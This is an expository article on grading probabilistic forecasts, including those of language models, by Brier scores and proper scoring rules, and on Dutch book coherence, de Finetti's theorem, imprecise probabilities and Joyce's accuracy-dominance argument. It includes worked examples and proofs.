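# Judging a model's bets by every world consistent with what is known

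## Scoring a bet by one outcome or by every possible outcome

A probabilistic forecast gives an event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.3 for rain tomorrow. People usually grade it by waiting to see whether the event happens, then comparing the number with the result. Over many forecasts, these comparisons form a track record.

A second method can score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The grader treats the stated probabilities as prices at which the forecaster would buy or sell bets, lists every way the questions could still turn out given present knowledge, and works out what the bets earn in each case. If some set of bets at those prices loses money in every case, the forecasts contain a mistake, however the questions turn out. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia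 of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers the long dispute over what it proves about rational belief. The method has a new use now that people ask language models about events many years away, because nobody can check those answers in time to act on them.

### Worlds, prices and payoffs

An event is anything that will either happen or not. A world (some papers write "atom" or "state") is one combination of outcomes for all the events in question. The possible worlds are those that current knowledge does not rule out.

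Suppose three or more candidates are running for a single post. A means that one particular candidate wins, and B means that another does. A forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.3 to A, 0.4 to B, and 0.8 to "A or B". These three statements have eight combinations of true and false, but four are impossible because the truth or falsity of A and B determines that of "A or B". A fifth is impossible because A and B cannot both happen. That leaves three possible worlds: A happens, B happens, or neither does.

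The list of possible worlds depends on what people know, so it can shrink as they learn more. If B's candidate drops out, two worlds remain, and a ticket on B at any price above zero becomes a certain loss, even though B is still logically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a "sure" loss can mean several things, among them a loss that follows by necessity and a loss that someone could foresee. Which meaning is used makes little difference in the A/B example, but it matters a great deal for mathematical questions, where a reasoner may be unable to tell which worlds are possible.

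Now turn the probabilities into prices. A ticket on an event pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and its price is the stated probability. The buyer's payoff is

stake × (outcome − price),

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and the stake is the number of tickets. A negative stake means selling. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses this formula for every bet in every world, and it gives the following results for a buyer of one ticket.

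| Ticket and price | If A happens | If B happens | If neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0.3 | pays 1, net +0.7 | pays 0, net −0.3 | pays 0, net −0.3 |
| B, at 0.4 | pays 0, net −0.4 | pays 1, net +0.6 | pays 0, net −0.4 |
| "A or B", at 0.8 | pays 1, net +0.2 | pays 1, net +0.2 | pays 0, net −0.8 |

The seller of a ticket has the buyer's net gains and losses with the signs reversed. A forecaster who means the price as a probability should be willing to take either side, since both break even on average if that probability is right.

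The bets can be hypothetical. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) apply the method to models' forecasts of stock returns and treat the "profit" purely as a measure of how inconsistent the forecasts are with one another, since nobody can trade on them.

### Grading by what happened

The most common way to score a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not.

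Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, complained that existing scores gave forecasters a reason to announce something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one used today. He worked through ten actual forecasts, made for occasions on which it rained three times, and they scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to answer 0.3 every time, which would have scored 0.42.

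A scoring rule, meaning any formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is in, is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if nothing else does as well. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, prove in two lines that the Brier score qualifies. Let *q* be the forecaster's real probability for the event and *p* the one the forecaster reports. With probability *q* the score is (1 − *p*)², and with probability 1 − *q* it is *p*², so the expected score is

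*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The reported number appears only in the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The second term is the uncertainty that remains no matter how honest the forecaster is.

Plain accuracy is the share of events that fell on the side of 0.5 the forecaster favored. It is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 gets the same credit for reporting 0.99. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy only as a sanity check.

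They are also wary of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Their example is a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1 percent is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5 percent to each of the other 95. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five front-runners became Pope, a rate of 20 percent rather than 10.

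The Brier score ranks the forecasters correctly, and a decomposition that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take from the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows why. When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the average score equals the uncertainty of the question set, plus the calibration error (the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each group), minus the resolution (the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency). This comes to 0.0099 + 0 − 0 for the flat forecaster and 0.0099 + 0.0005 − 0.0019, or about 0.0085, for the informed one. The informed forecaster scores better because the resolution it gained by picking out the front-runners is larger than its calibration error.

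### Luck, small samples and long waits

Even a proper score grades one draw from the possible worlds. The three prices in the A/B example have an average Brier score of 0.23 if A happens, 0.16 if B happens and 0.30 if neither does, although the forecaster knew the same things and wrote the same numbers each time. (Another set of prices would do better in all three worlds.)

Averaging over many questions removes this luck only if the questions are independent, and often they are not. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that, in September 2024, forecasts a batch of political and economic questions for 2025. Most of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible results. A forecaster who assumes one winner does badly about half the time and very well the other half, and so has a better chance of finishing first among many entrants.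 The winner of one human contest admitted to arranging answers to improve the chance of finishing first. The scoring rule is still proper in these cases, but the prize for first place rewards variance.

The number of questions needed is also larger than most tournaments supply. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an evaluator needs about 350 resolved forecasts for an 80 percent chance of detecting a forecaster whose Brier score beats the market's by 0.02. Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. Close contests therefore need the most questions, and the contest between AI systems and the best human forecasters has become close. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of professionals on 99 shared questions. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question, with a 95 percent interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. Wilson's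 (2026) analysis of the summer round, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a gap of 0.26 points, too small for the sample to show who was better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from people with outstanding records, but cautions that such results "depend on realized questions and are inherently stochastic".

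Those questions resolved within months. Researchers who want a grade sooner use backtesting, which means asking a model about events that have already happened while trying to keep later information from it. Paleka and colleagues catalog the ways this goes wrong. Suppose a tester in 2025 poses a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows the date of the test can work out that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the tester already has a result. Search tools also leak later information. When the researchers restricted a search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which drew wide attention only with the pandemic.

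Backtesting cannot help with questions about the 2030s. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of old forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead and learned little, partly because the forecasters had often worded them too vaguely to judge. Some questions never resolve, such as "Will Q happen if P does?" when P doesn't happen.

This is why researchers on AI forecasting have gone back to de Finetti. Long-range questions are among the most important for decisions, and if models become better forecasters than people, human judgment cannot replace the missing outcomes as a way to grade them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Each check tests one logical relation between forecasts,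 such as that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about a stock's return on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead. They could grade the answers at once because they knew how the events were logically related, even without knowing any of the outcomes.

### What only the outcome supplies

A grade that ignores outcomes does not show whether a forecaster knows anything. Prices are coherent if they fit at least one probability distribution over the possible worlds, and there are many such distributions. In the example, lowering the third price from 0.8 to 0.7 makes the three prices coherent, whether A's candidate is the runaway favorite or has no chance. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150 percent and is still perfectly coherent. In their work on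 consistency checks, Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50 percent to every question passes several of their tests, including the negation check.

In the cardinals example, the informed forecaster's hundred prices are incoherent because they add up to 0.975, when one of the hundred is certain to become Pope and the prices should add up to 1, as the flat forecaster's do. The informed forecaster still had the better Brier score because they knew something about the Church, and only the result of the conclave could reveal that knowledge.

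### Four questions about a row of payoffs

Each row of the table above lists what one bet earns in each possible world. Someone who calls a bet good or bad may be answering any of four questions about its row, and the same bet can be good by one and bad by another.

None of the three tickets makes the forecaster lose in every world, whether the forecaster buys or sells it, but a bettor who combines all three can guarantee that the forecaster loses.

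In the worst world, a buyer loses 0.3 on A, 0.4 on B and 0.8 on "A or B". The size of this loss doesn't show whether the buyer is certain to lose. A bet that loses 0.1 in every world has a smaller worst-case loss than the ticket on A, but the buyer has a chance of a gain only with the ticket on A.

*Is there a world with a very large gain?* A buyer who spends 1 on 1,000 tickets for an event priced at 0.001 nets 999 if the event happens and loses 1 otherwise. The possible gain of 999 is poor evidence of a good bet, since anyone can create one like it by buying enough tickets on something improbable. Large gains become informative when they can grow without limit. Andrews mentions a standard of this kind that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues devised for probabilities of logical statements. It requires that no computable trading strategy earn unbounded profits against those probabilities. Andrews's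 own measure caps the total stake at 1, which keeps every gain and loss small.

How much the 1,000 tickets earn on average depends entirely on how likely the event is. At a probability of 0.01 they earn 9, and at 0.0001 they lose 0.9.

Computing the average requires a probability for each world, while the other three questions need only the list of worlds and the payoffs. The forecaster in the example cannot supply these probabilities, because no set of probabilities for the three worlds fits all three prices. The prices of A and B imply probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for "neither", so the ticket on "A or B" loses 0.1 on average. The price of "A or B" implies 0.2 for "neither", in which case the same ticket breaks even on average.

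## Guaranteed loss and the Dutch book theorem

A bettor can profit from the inconsistency among the forecaster's three prices. The bettor buys a ticket on A at 0.3 and one on B at 0.4, for a total of 0.7, and sells the forecaster a ticket on "A or B" for 0.8, which leaves the bettor 0.1 ahead. If the candidate in A or B wins, the bettor collects 1 on one ticket and pays out 1 on another. If neither wins, no ticket pays. The bettor therefore keeps the 0.1 in all three worlds.

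A set of bets like this, made at a person's own prices and sure to lose them money overall in every possible world, is called a Dutch book. The origin of the name is obscure. In a survey also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek finds it in print by 1955, when one writer reported it as bookmakers' slang.

In 1931 de Finetti proved that prices on finitely many events escape every Dutch book if and only if they are coherent, meaning that under some single distribution the price of each event equals the total probability of the worlds in which it happens. He concluded that the results of the classical calculus of probability are "nothing else but consequences" of his definition (as translated in Mundici (2021), *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*). For example, nobody has to assume that the probabilities of incompatible events add up, because anyone whose prices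 don't add up is open to a Dutch book.

### Why the theorem is true

The easiest proof is geometric. The three prices are the coordinates of a point, (0.3, 0.4, 0.8). Each possible world is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The world where A happens is (1, 0, 1), the world where B happens is (0, 1, 1), and the world where neither happens is (0, 0, 0).

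A probability distribution gives a mixture of these points, which is the sum of each world's point multiplied by its probability. The coherent price lists are exactly these mixtures. In the example they fill a triangle with the three worlds at its corners, and the forecaster's prices lie off it. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, credits this picture to de Finetti and derives both halves of the theorem from it.

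Let *p* be the list of prices, *w* a world and *b* the bettor's list of stakes, with negative stakes for tickets sold. For two lists *x* and *y*, let *x*·*y* be the sum of the products of their matching entries. The bettor's total payoff in world *w* is *b*·(*w* − *p*).

**Coherent prices allow no Dutch book.** If a probability distribution over the worlds fits the prices, then the average of the worlds under that distribution is *p*. The bettor's average payoff is therefore *b*·(*p* − *p*) = 0. Payoffs that average zero cannot all be positive, so no choice of stakes wins in every world.

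**Incoherent prices always allow one.** Suppose *p* lies outside the set of mixtures.

1. The set of mixtures is closed (it includes its own edges) and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). One of its points is therefore closest to *p*. Call it *q*.
2. Pick any world *w* and move from *q* a small fraction *t* of the way toward it. The new point is still a mixture, so it cannot be closer to *p* than *q* is. Its squared distance from *p* is |*q* − *p*|² + 2*t*(*q* − *p*)·(*w* − *q*) + *t*²|*w* − *q*|². If (*q* − *p*)·(*w* − *q*) were negative, a small enough *t* would bring this below |*q* − *p*|², which is impossible. So (*q* − *p*)·(*w* − *q*) is zero or more.
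3. Let the bettor's stakes be *b* = *q* − *p*. The payoff in world *w* is (*q* − *p*)·(*w* − *p*), which equals (*q* − *p*)·(*w* − *q*) + |*q* − *p*|². This is at least |*q* − *p*|², a positive number, and *w* could have been any world.

The bettor buys the bets that the forecaster priced below the nearest coherent list and sells those priced above it. In the example, the nearest list is (0.333, 0.433, 0.767), so the stakes are 0.033 on A, 0.033 on B and −0.033 on "A or B". This is the book from the start of this section on a smaller scale.

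Philosophers often treat the result that coherent prices are safe from guaranteed loss as a separate "converse" theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955, but Mundici gives page numbers for both halves in de Finetti's 1931 paper and denies that there was any converse left to prove. The argument for coherence needs this half, because without it coherent forecasters might be just as exposed to guaranteed loss as incoherent ones. Hájek offers the analogy that people who break any given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rule if the people who follow it die too.

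### How much a bettor can guarantee

The theorem sorts price lists into coherent and incoherent, but a list that is off by a rounding error is surely better than one that is off by half. The size of the bettor's sure win is a natural measure, except that doubling every stake doubles it. The cap of 1 that Andrews puts on the total stake, counting tickets bought and sold alike, prevents this. The guaranteed profit is the answer to this problem:

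choose stakes *b* and a number *t* to make *t* as large as possible, subject to

- *b*·(*w* − *p*) ≥ *t* for every possible world *w*, and
- |*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + … + |*bₙ*| ≤ 1.

*t* is the bettor's smallest payoff across the worlds. It is never negative, since the bettor can stake nothing, and by de Finetti's theorem it is zero exactly when the prices are coherent. Splitting each stake into a nonnegative amount bought and a nonnegative amount sold replaces the absolute values with sums. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

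In the A/B example the best stakes are a third of a ticket on each event.

| Bet | If A happens | If B happens | If neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1/3 of A at 0.3 | +0.233 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| Buy 1/3 of B at 0.4 | −0.133 | +0.200 | −0.133 |
| Sell 1/3 of "A or B" at 0.8 | −0.067 | −0.067 | +0.267 |
| Total | +0.033 | +0.033 | +0.033 |

No bettor with a total stake of 1 can guarantee more than 0.033. Each of the forecaster's prices differs by 0.033 from the matching price in the coherent list 0.333, 0.433 and 0.767. If the worlds had the probabilities that give these coherent prices, each ticket would be worth 0.033 more or less than the forecaster's price, so the bettor could earn at most 0.033 on average. The guaranteed payoff is the smallest payoff in any world, which cannot exceed the average.

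This link between profit and distance holds for every price list. The guaranteed profit equals the largest single price change needed to reach the nearest coherent prices, where "nearest" means that the largest change is as small as possible. Andrews and Sarkar prove it by duality, the principle that pairs a maximization problem with a minimization problem that has the same answer:

- The bettor's smallest payoff over the worlds is also the smallest average payoff over all probability distributions, because an average cannot fall below the smallest number in it. So the guaranteed profit is the maximum over stakes *b* of the minimum over coherent lists *q* of *b*·(*q* − *p*).
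- The minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. It applies because the payoff is linear in *b* and in *q*, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets.
- The bettor now chooses stakes after seeing *q*. The best choice is to put the whole stake on the event where *q* and *p* differ most, which earns exactly that difference. What remains is to find the *q* that makes the largest difference smallest.

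A guaranteed profit of 0.05 therefore means that at least one price must move by at least 0.05 to make the list coherent. It doesn't show which price is wrong. The forecaster in the example may have priced A and B perfectly and made a mistake only on "A or B", in which case the nearest coherent list would make two good prices worse while improving the bad one.

The cap also determines how distance from coherence is measured. If the bettor could trade up to one whole ticket on each event, the guaranteed profit in the example would be 0.1, the smallest possible *total* of the three price changes needed for coherence. *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015) also matches distance-based measures of incoherence with measures based on Dutch books. Neither cap is the correct one, and switching between them could reverse the ranking of two forecasters.

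The guaranteed profit also depends on which events the forecaster prices. If the forecaster had priced only A and B, the profit would have been zero. Adding an event can raise the profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ticket. Comparing forecasters, or the language models that Andrews and Sarkar test with this program, is therefore fair only if they all price the same events.

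### From a sure loss to an irrational belief

Everyone accepts the Dutch book theorem, but people disagree about whether it shows that a person with incoherent beliefs is irrational. Hájek lays out the usual argument in four steps: your degrees of belief match your betting prices; incoherent prices allow a Dutch book; a Dutch book at your prices leaves you open to losses whatever happens; and it is irrational to be open to such losses. The second step is the theorem, and the other three are open to objection.

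De Finetti defined a degree of belief as the rate at which someone would bet. Michael Titelbaum, in a chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), explains that few philosophers still accept this definition because people's betting varies over time, and then it gives no clear answer about what they believe. The common view now is only that a rational person with a given degree of belief would bet in a certain way. Even this weaker link between belief and betting has exceptions, such as bets on events nobody could ever verify. A grader of stated forecasts can do without the link, because the forecasts themselves are the prices, but the verdict then applies only to the forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar accept this limit for language models, whose answers may or may not correspond to anything worth calling a belief.

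A blunter objection is that nobody has to bet. A person with incoherent prices can turn the bettor away, or live where there are no such bettors. Hájek notes that only people who go to Venice risk a painful death in Venice, but this is hardly a reason to avoid the city. An incoherent person could even win in every world, if a benefactor offered them a Dutch book with the sides of every bet swapped. Hájek calls this a "Czech book".

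Hájek also gave a fairly technical answer to the Czech book. If people accept bets they consider favorable as well as those they consider exactly fair, then coherent people will also accept sure gains, and only sure losses will be unique to incoherent people.

To address refusal to bet, some defenders of the argument start from games in which a person has to post prices and an opponent then picks the stakes. Posting incoherent prices against an opponent who wants to win is plainly a mistake. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this only shows which prices to post in such a game, and most of life is not a game of this kind.

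People can also refuse a bet with good reason because whoever offers it may know something they don't. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, excludes this possibility by giving the bettor the person's prices but no information about the world that the person lacks. This restriction does not rule out any Dutch book, because a Dutch book never depends on inside information. The bettor in the A/B example does not know who will win. A bettor who did know could make more money in the actual world, but would lose those same bets in other worlds.

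Ramsey gave the best reply to the refuser, treating the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. A ticket on A plus a ticket on B pays the same as a ticket on "A or B" in every world, yet the forecaster values the pair at 0.7 and the single ticket at 0.8. Ramsey thought it absurd for someone's choice to depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Armendt calls this fault "divided-mind" inconsistency, and a person can have it without betting. Duality supports this reading because it equates the guaranteed profit with a distance between two lists of numbers, with no bettor involved.

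### Bundles, buses and money

Ramsey's reply assumes that the forecaster values the pair of tickets at the sum of their prices. Philosophers call this the package principle, and it can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two wagers but refuse to take both, because then he might have to walk home. In Hájek's example, he is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so placing a bet on Labour lowers the value of a bet on her good mood.

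Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that a rational person can be open to a Dutch book made of infinitely many bets. In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them without penalty, but God expels her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she decides about the others, yet taking them all gets her expelled. The example doesn't affect de Finetti's theorem, which needs only finitely many bets, but it weakens the case for extending the theorem to infinite sums of probabilities, an extension de Finetti himself opposed.

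Money is a poor measure of value, since the last two dollars of the man at the bus stop matter more to him than the two before. De Finetti's remedy was to keep the stakes small, though Ramsey had already pointed out that people may not bother with trivial amounts. Another is to settle the bets in units of value, or utility, instead of dollars. But the standard way to define utility is to prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities. As Hájek says, this proof is already an argument for having probabilities, so the Dutch book argument is redundant.

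David Christensen tries to make the argument independent of losing money. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) starts from the thought that believing P while disbelieving "P or Q" is a mistake, and that being more confident of P than of "P or Q" looks like the same mistake in degrees. He argues elsewhere that if a Bayesian police force tortured everyone with incoherent beliefs, incoherence would be unwise, but not in the sense that matters. His later version of the argument considers "simple agents", who care only about money and value each dollar equally. He reasons that if their incoherent beliefs justify bets that are certain to lose, the beliefs are defective, and would be defective in anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that beliefs justify bets only in combination with preferences, so the defect could lie in the combination.

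A result in Mundici gives Christensen's analogy a firmer basis. Someone who prices several events at 1 each is coherent if and only if all the events can happen together. If they can't, a bettor sells that person a ticket on each of the *m* events, collecting *m* and paying back at most *m* − 1. Ordinary logical consistency is thus the special case of coherence in which every price is 1. The analogy fits less well when there is only one price, as with a person who is not quite certain of a proven theorem. That case raises the question of how much logic a rational person has to know.

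Even granting the package principle and a suitable unit of value, the argument assumes part of its conclusion. Brian Hedden, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, points out that calling a bet fair when its expected value is zero already assumes that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. A sure loss is also not the worst thing that can happen to a bettor. Hájek would rather lose a penny for certain than take a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. The Encyclopedia itself concludes that, under idealized assumptions about how beliefs guide choices, a Dutch book does reveal a defect in how someone evaluates options, but that this defect need not make the person irrational overall. This modest conclusion is enough for grading a list of forecasts, because a list that gives one set of payoffs two prices is faulty.

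### Separate prices for buying and selling

So far the forecaster has had to buy and sell at the same price. This is demanding for someone who knows little about an event and would rather not trade. The statistician Peter Walley removed the requirement in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). In his theory, a person states the highest price at which they would buy each ticket and the lowest at which they would sell it, and may decline to trade at prices in between. A well-informed forecaster might buy at 0.29 and sell at 0.31, while one who knows little might buy at 0.1 and sell at 0.8.

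A bettor now has to buy at the forecaster's selling prices and sell at the forecaster's buying prices. Walley says that the forecaster avoids sure loss if no set of bets on these terms wins for the bettor in every world. The forecaster avoids sure loss if and only if at least one probability distribution gives every event a probability between its buying and selling prices, which is a looser version of de Finetti's condition.

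The proof is nearly the same as before. If such a distribution exists, every ticket the bettor buys costs at least its average value and every ticket the bettor sells goes for at most its average value, so the bettor's average payoff is zero or less and cannot be positive in every world. If no such distribution exists, the price lists between the two sets of prices form a box that doesn't touch the set of coherent lists. A flat surface then separates the box from the coherent lists, as one earlier separated a single point from them, and the surface's direction gives the bettor's stakes.

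Suppose the forecaster in the example raises each selling price by 0.02 and lowers each buying price by 0.02. The bettor buys A at 0.32 and B at 0.42, sells "A or B" at 0.78, and still makes 0.04 in every world. With a margin of 0.04, the first two tickets cost 0.78 and the third sells for only 0.76, so the bettor no longer profits. The break-even margin is 0.033, which is the guaranteed profit per ticket at the original prices. By duality, this is also the largest change to any one price needed to reach the nearest coherent list, so a coherent list lies within the margins exactly when they are at least that large.

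Avoiding sure loss is a weak requirement. A forecaster who would buy every ticket only at 0 and sell only at 1 always meets it, though those prices give no information about the events. Walley added a stronger condition, that each price take account of what the others imply. Suppose A and B cannot both happen. Someone willing to pay 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B is committed to paying 0.7 for the pair, so a top buying price of 0.6 for "A or B" is too low. No bettor can profit from that lapse, but the forecaster has overlooked a consequence of their own offers.

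### What coherent prices can still get wrong

With single prices, every corner of the triangle is a coherent list, so dogmatism passes the test here, as it did for stock returns. Someone certain that an obscure fourth candidate will beat A and B would price all three tickets at 0, and no bettor could guarantee a profit against that person.

At a price of 0, though, the forecaster would give away tickets on A, which can never earn them anything and costs them 1 if A happens. Hájek calls this a semi-Dutch book, after work by the philosopher Abner Shimony. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem as though coherence also ruled out such deals, but that holds only if every possible world has a probability above zero. The forecaster is certain that A won't happen, so they can ignore the possible loss without contradiction.

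Coherence also leaves room for disagreement about each new question. Given coherent prices on some events, the prices for one more event that keep the whole list coherent form an interval, a result de Finetti called the fundamental theorem of probability. With A at 0.3 and B at 0.4, the price of "A or B" has to be 0.7. But if at least two other candidates are running, a ticket on one of them can have any price from 0 to 0.3.

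The test depends on the list of possible worlds, which the theorem takes as given. Suppose a forecaster prices A at 0.3, B at 0.4 and "A or B" at 0.6, and a tester assumes as before that only one candidate can win. The tester can make a Dutch book by selling a third of a ticket on A and a third on B and buying a third on "A or B", for a profit of 0.033 in every world on the list. But suppose the rules actually allow two candidates to share the post. If both win, the tester loses 0.3. The forecaster's prices were coherent, since they fit a probability of 0.1 for a shared win, 0.2 for A alone, 0.3 for B alone and 0.4 for neither.

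If the rules forbid sharing and the tester doesn't know it, the tester makes the opposite error and passes the same prices when they should fail. In general, adding worlds to the list can lower the guaranteed profit but never raise it.

A tester and a forecaster may know different things, so someone has to decide whose knowledge determines which worlds count as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew holds that a sure loss reveals irrationality only if it occurs in every world that is possible as far as the person betting can tell. By that standard, a forecaster who doesn't know whether the post can be shared makes no mistake with prices of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, even if the tester has read the rules and knows that it can't.

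## Forecasts that are less accurate in every world

According to the Dutch book argument, incoherent forecasts are flawed because a bettor could profit from them. In 1979 the philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected that losing money is irrelevant to whether a person's beliefs are true. The philosopher James Joyce took the objection seriously, and in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) he built on earlier work by de Finetti to give an argument about accuracy instead of money. He argued that for every incoherent list of forecasts, some coherent list is more accurate in every possible world. The full theorem also establishes that no list is more accurate than a coherent one in every possible world.

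One list dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible world. In the A/B example, the nearest coherent list dominates the forecaster's prices. The table gives the total squared error over the three questions, so lower is better.

| Forecasts for A, B and "A or B" | If A happens | If B happens | If neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| 0.333, 0.433, 0.767 | 0.687 | 0.487 | 0.887 |

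The second list is better by 0.0033 whoever wins, so the forecaster could have known before the election that it would score better.

### Why the nearest coherent list always wins

As before, let *p* be the point whose coordinates are the forecasts, and let each possible world be a corner of the set of coherent lists. The total Brier score in a world is the squared straight-line distance from *p* to that world's corner, so a list closer than *p* to every corner is more accurate in every world.

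Let *q* be the coherent point nearest to *p*, let *w* be any corner, and draw the triangle *p*, *q*, *w*. The angle at *q* cannot be smaller than a right angle, for the reason given in the Dutch book proof: a short step from *q* toward *w* would otherwise lead to a coherent point closer to *p*. By Pythagoras, a right angle at *q* gives

|*p* − *w*|² = |*q* − *w*|² + |*p* − *q*|²,

and a wider angle makes the left side larger still. Moving from *p* to *q* therefore improves the total score by at least |*p* − *q*|², the squared distance to coherence, in every world. In the example the angle is a right angle for all three corners, so the gain is exactly 3 × (1/30)², or 0.0033, each time.

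No other list can guarantee a larger gain over *p* than *q* does. Since *q* is a mixture of the corners, we can assign probabilities to the worlds so that the corners average to *q*. Under those probabilities, moving from *p* to any list *r* gains |*p* − *q*|² − |*r* − *q*|² on average, which is at most |*p* − *q*|². A guaranteed gain cannot exceed the average gain, so it is also at most |*p* − *q*|².

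The other half of the theorem holds because the Brier score is strictly proper. If a list of forecasts fits some probability distribution over the worlds, each forecast has a better expected score under that distribution than any other number would. Any other list therefore has a worse expected total, so it must score worse in at least one world. This is true even of dogmatic forecasts. Someone who puts all three events at 0 would give away tickets that might pay, but any other list scores worse than theirs if neither A nor B happens.

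### From squared error to any proper score

De Finetti's version was still about money. In the game that Joyce describes, a player receives a dollar, states a number for each event, and pays back the average squared error. A player who answers 0.6 for an event and 0.2 for its negation pays back 10 cents if the event happens and 50 cents if it doesn't. Answers of 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved a cent either way. The designers of a game can choose any penalty, but someone making an argument about accuracy has to explain why squared error is the right measure of accuracy.

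Joyce first rules out calibration. Suppose someone has good evidence for two of four claims and gives those two a probability of 0.9 each, and the other two 0.5 each. They then learn that exactly two of the four claims are true, but not which two. Lowering the first two forecasts to 0.5 would guarantee perfect calibration but would mean ignoring the evidence.

He then lays down six conditions for a measure of inaccuracy and proves the first half of the theorem for every measure that meets them: each incoherent list has a coherent one that dominates it. Four are fairly mild:

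- Inaccuracy is never negative, changes smoothly, and grows without limit as beliefs move away from the truth.
- It depends only on how strongly the person believes each claim and on whether the claim is true.
- Moving one belief closer to the truth, with the rest unchanged, always reduces it.
- Errors of the same size count the same in every world.

The other two conditions concern compromises between two sets of beliefs that are equally inaccurate. The set halfway between them must be less inaccurate than either, and two compromises that lean equally far toward opposite sets must be as inaccurate as each other. Squared error meets all six conditions. Joyce suspected that other kinds of measure do too, but was not certain.

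Maher's *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* argues that two of Joyce's six conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them. One weak point is the halfway condition. Joyce justifies it by arguing that if a change of belief doesn't improve accuracy, a change twice as large in the same direction shouldn't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* explains that this shows only that the halfway set is no more inaccurate than the two sets it lies between.

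The difference matters because the theorem fails under absolute error, which is the size of the gap between forecast and outcome. By that measure, the halfway set is exactly as inaccurate as the other two. For example, if exactly one of three events will happen, forecasts of 1/3 each are coherent and have a total error of 4/3 in every world. Forecasts of 0 each are incoherent but have a total error of 1 in every world, and no coherent set has a lower error in every world.

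Predd, Seiringer and colleagues proved both halves under simpler conditions in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007, published in a journal in 2009). The scoring rule must be strictly proper and continuous, and the total score must be the sum of the scores for the separate events. Absolute error doesn't meet these conditions because it isn't proper. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and 0.47 from reporting 0.65.

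Their proof follows the geometric one, with a different notion of distance. Let *s*(1, *y*) be the penalty for a forecast of *y* if the event happens, and *s*(0, *y*) the penalty if it doesn't. If the event's probability is *x*, the expected extra penalty for forecasting *y* instead of *x* is

*x*[*s*(1, *y*) − *s*(1, *x*)] + (1 − *x*)[*s*(0, *y*) − *s*(0, *x*)].

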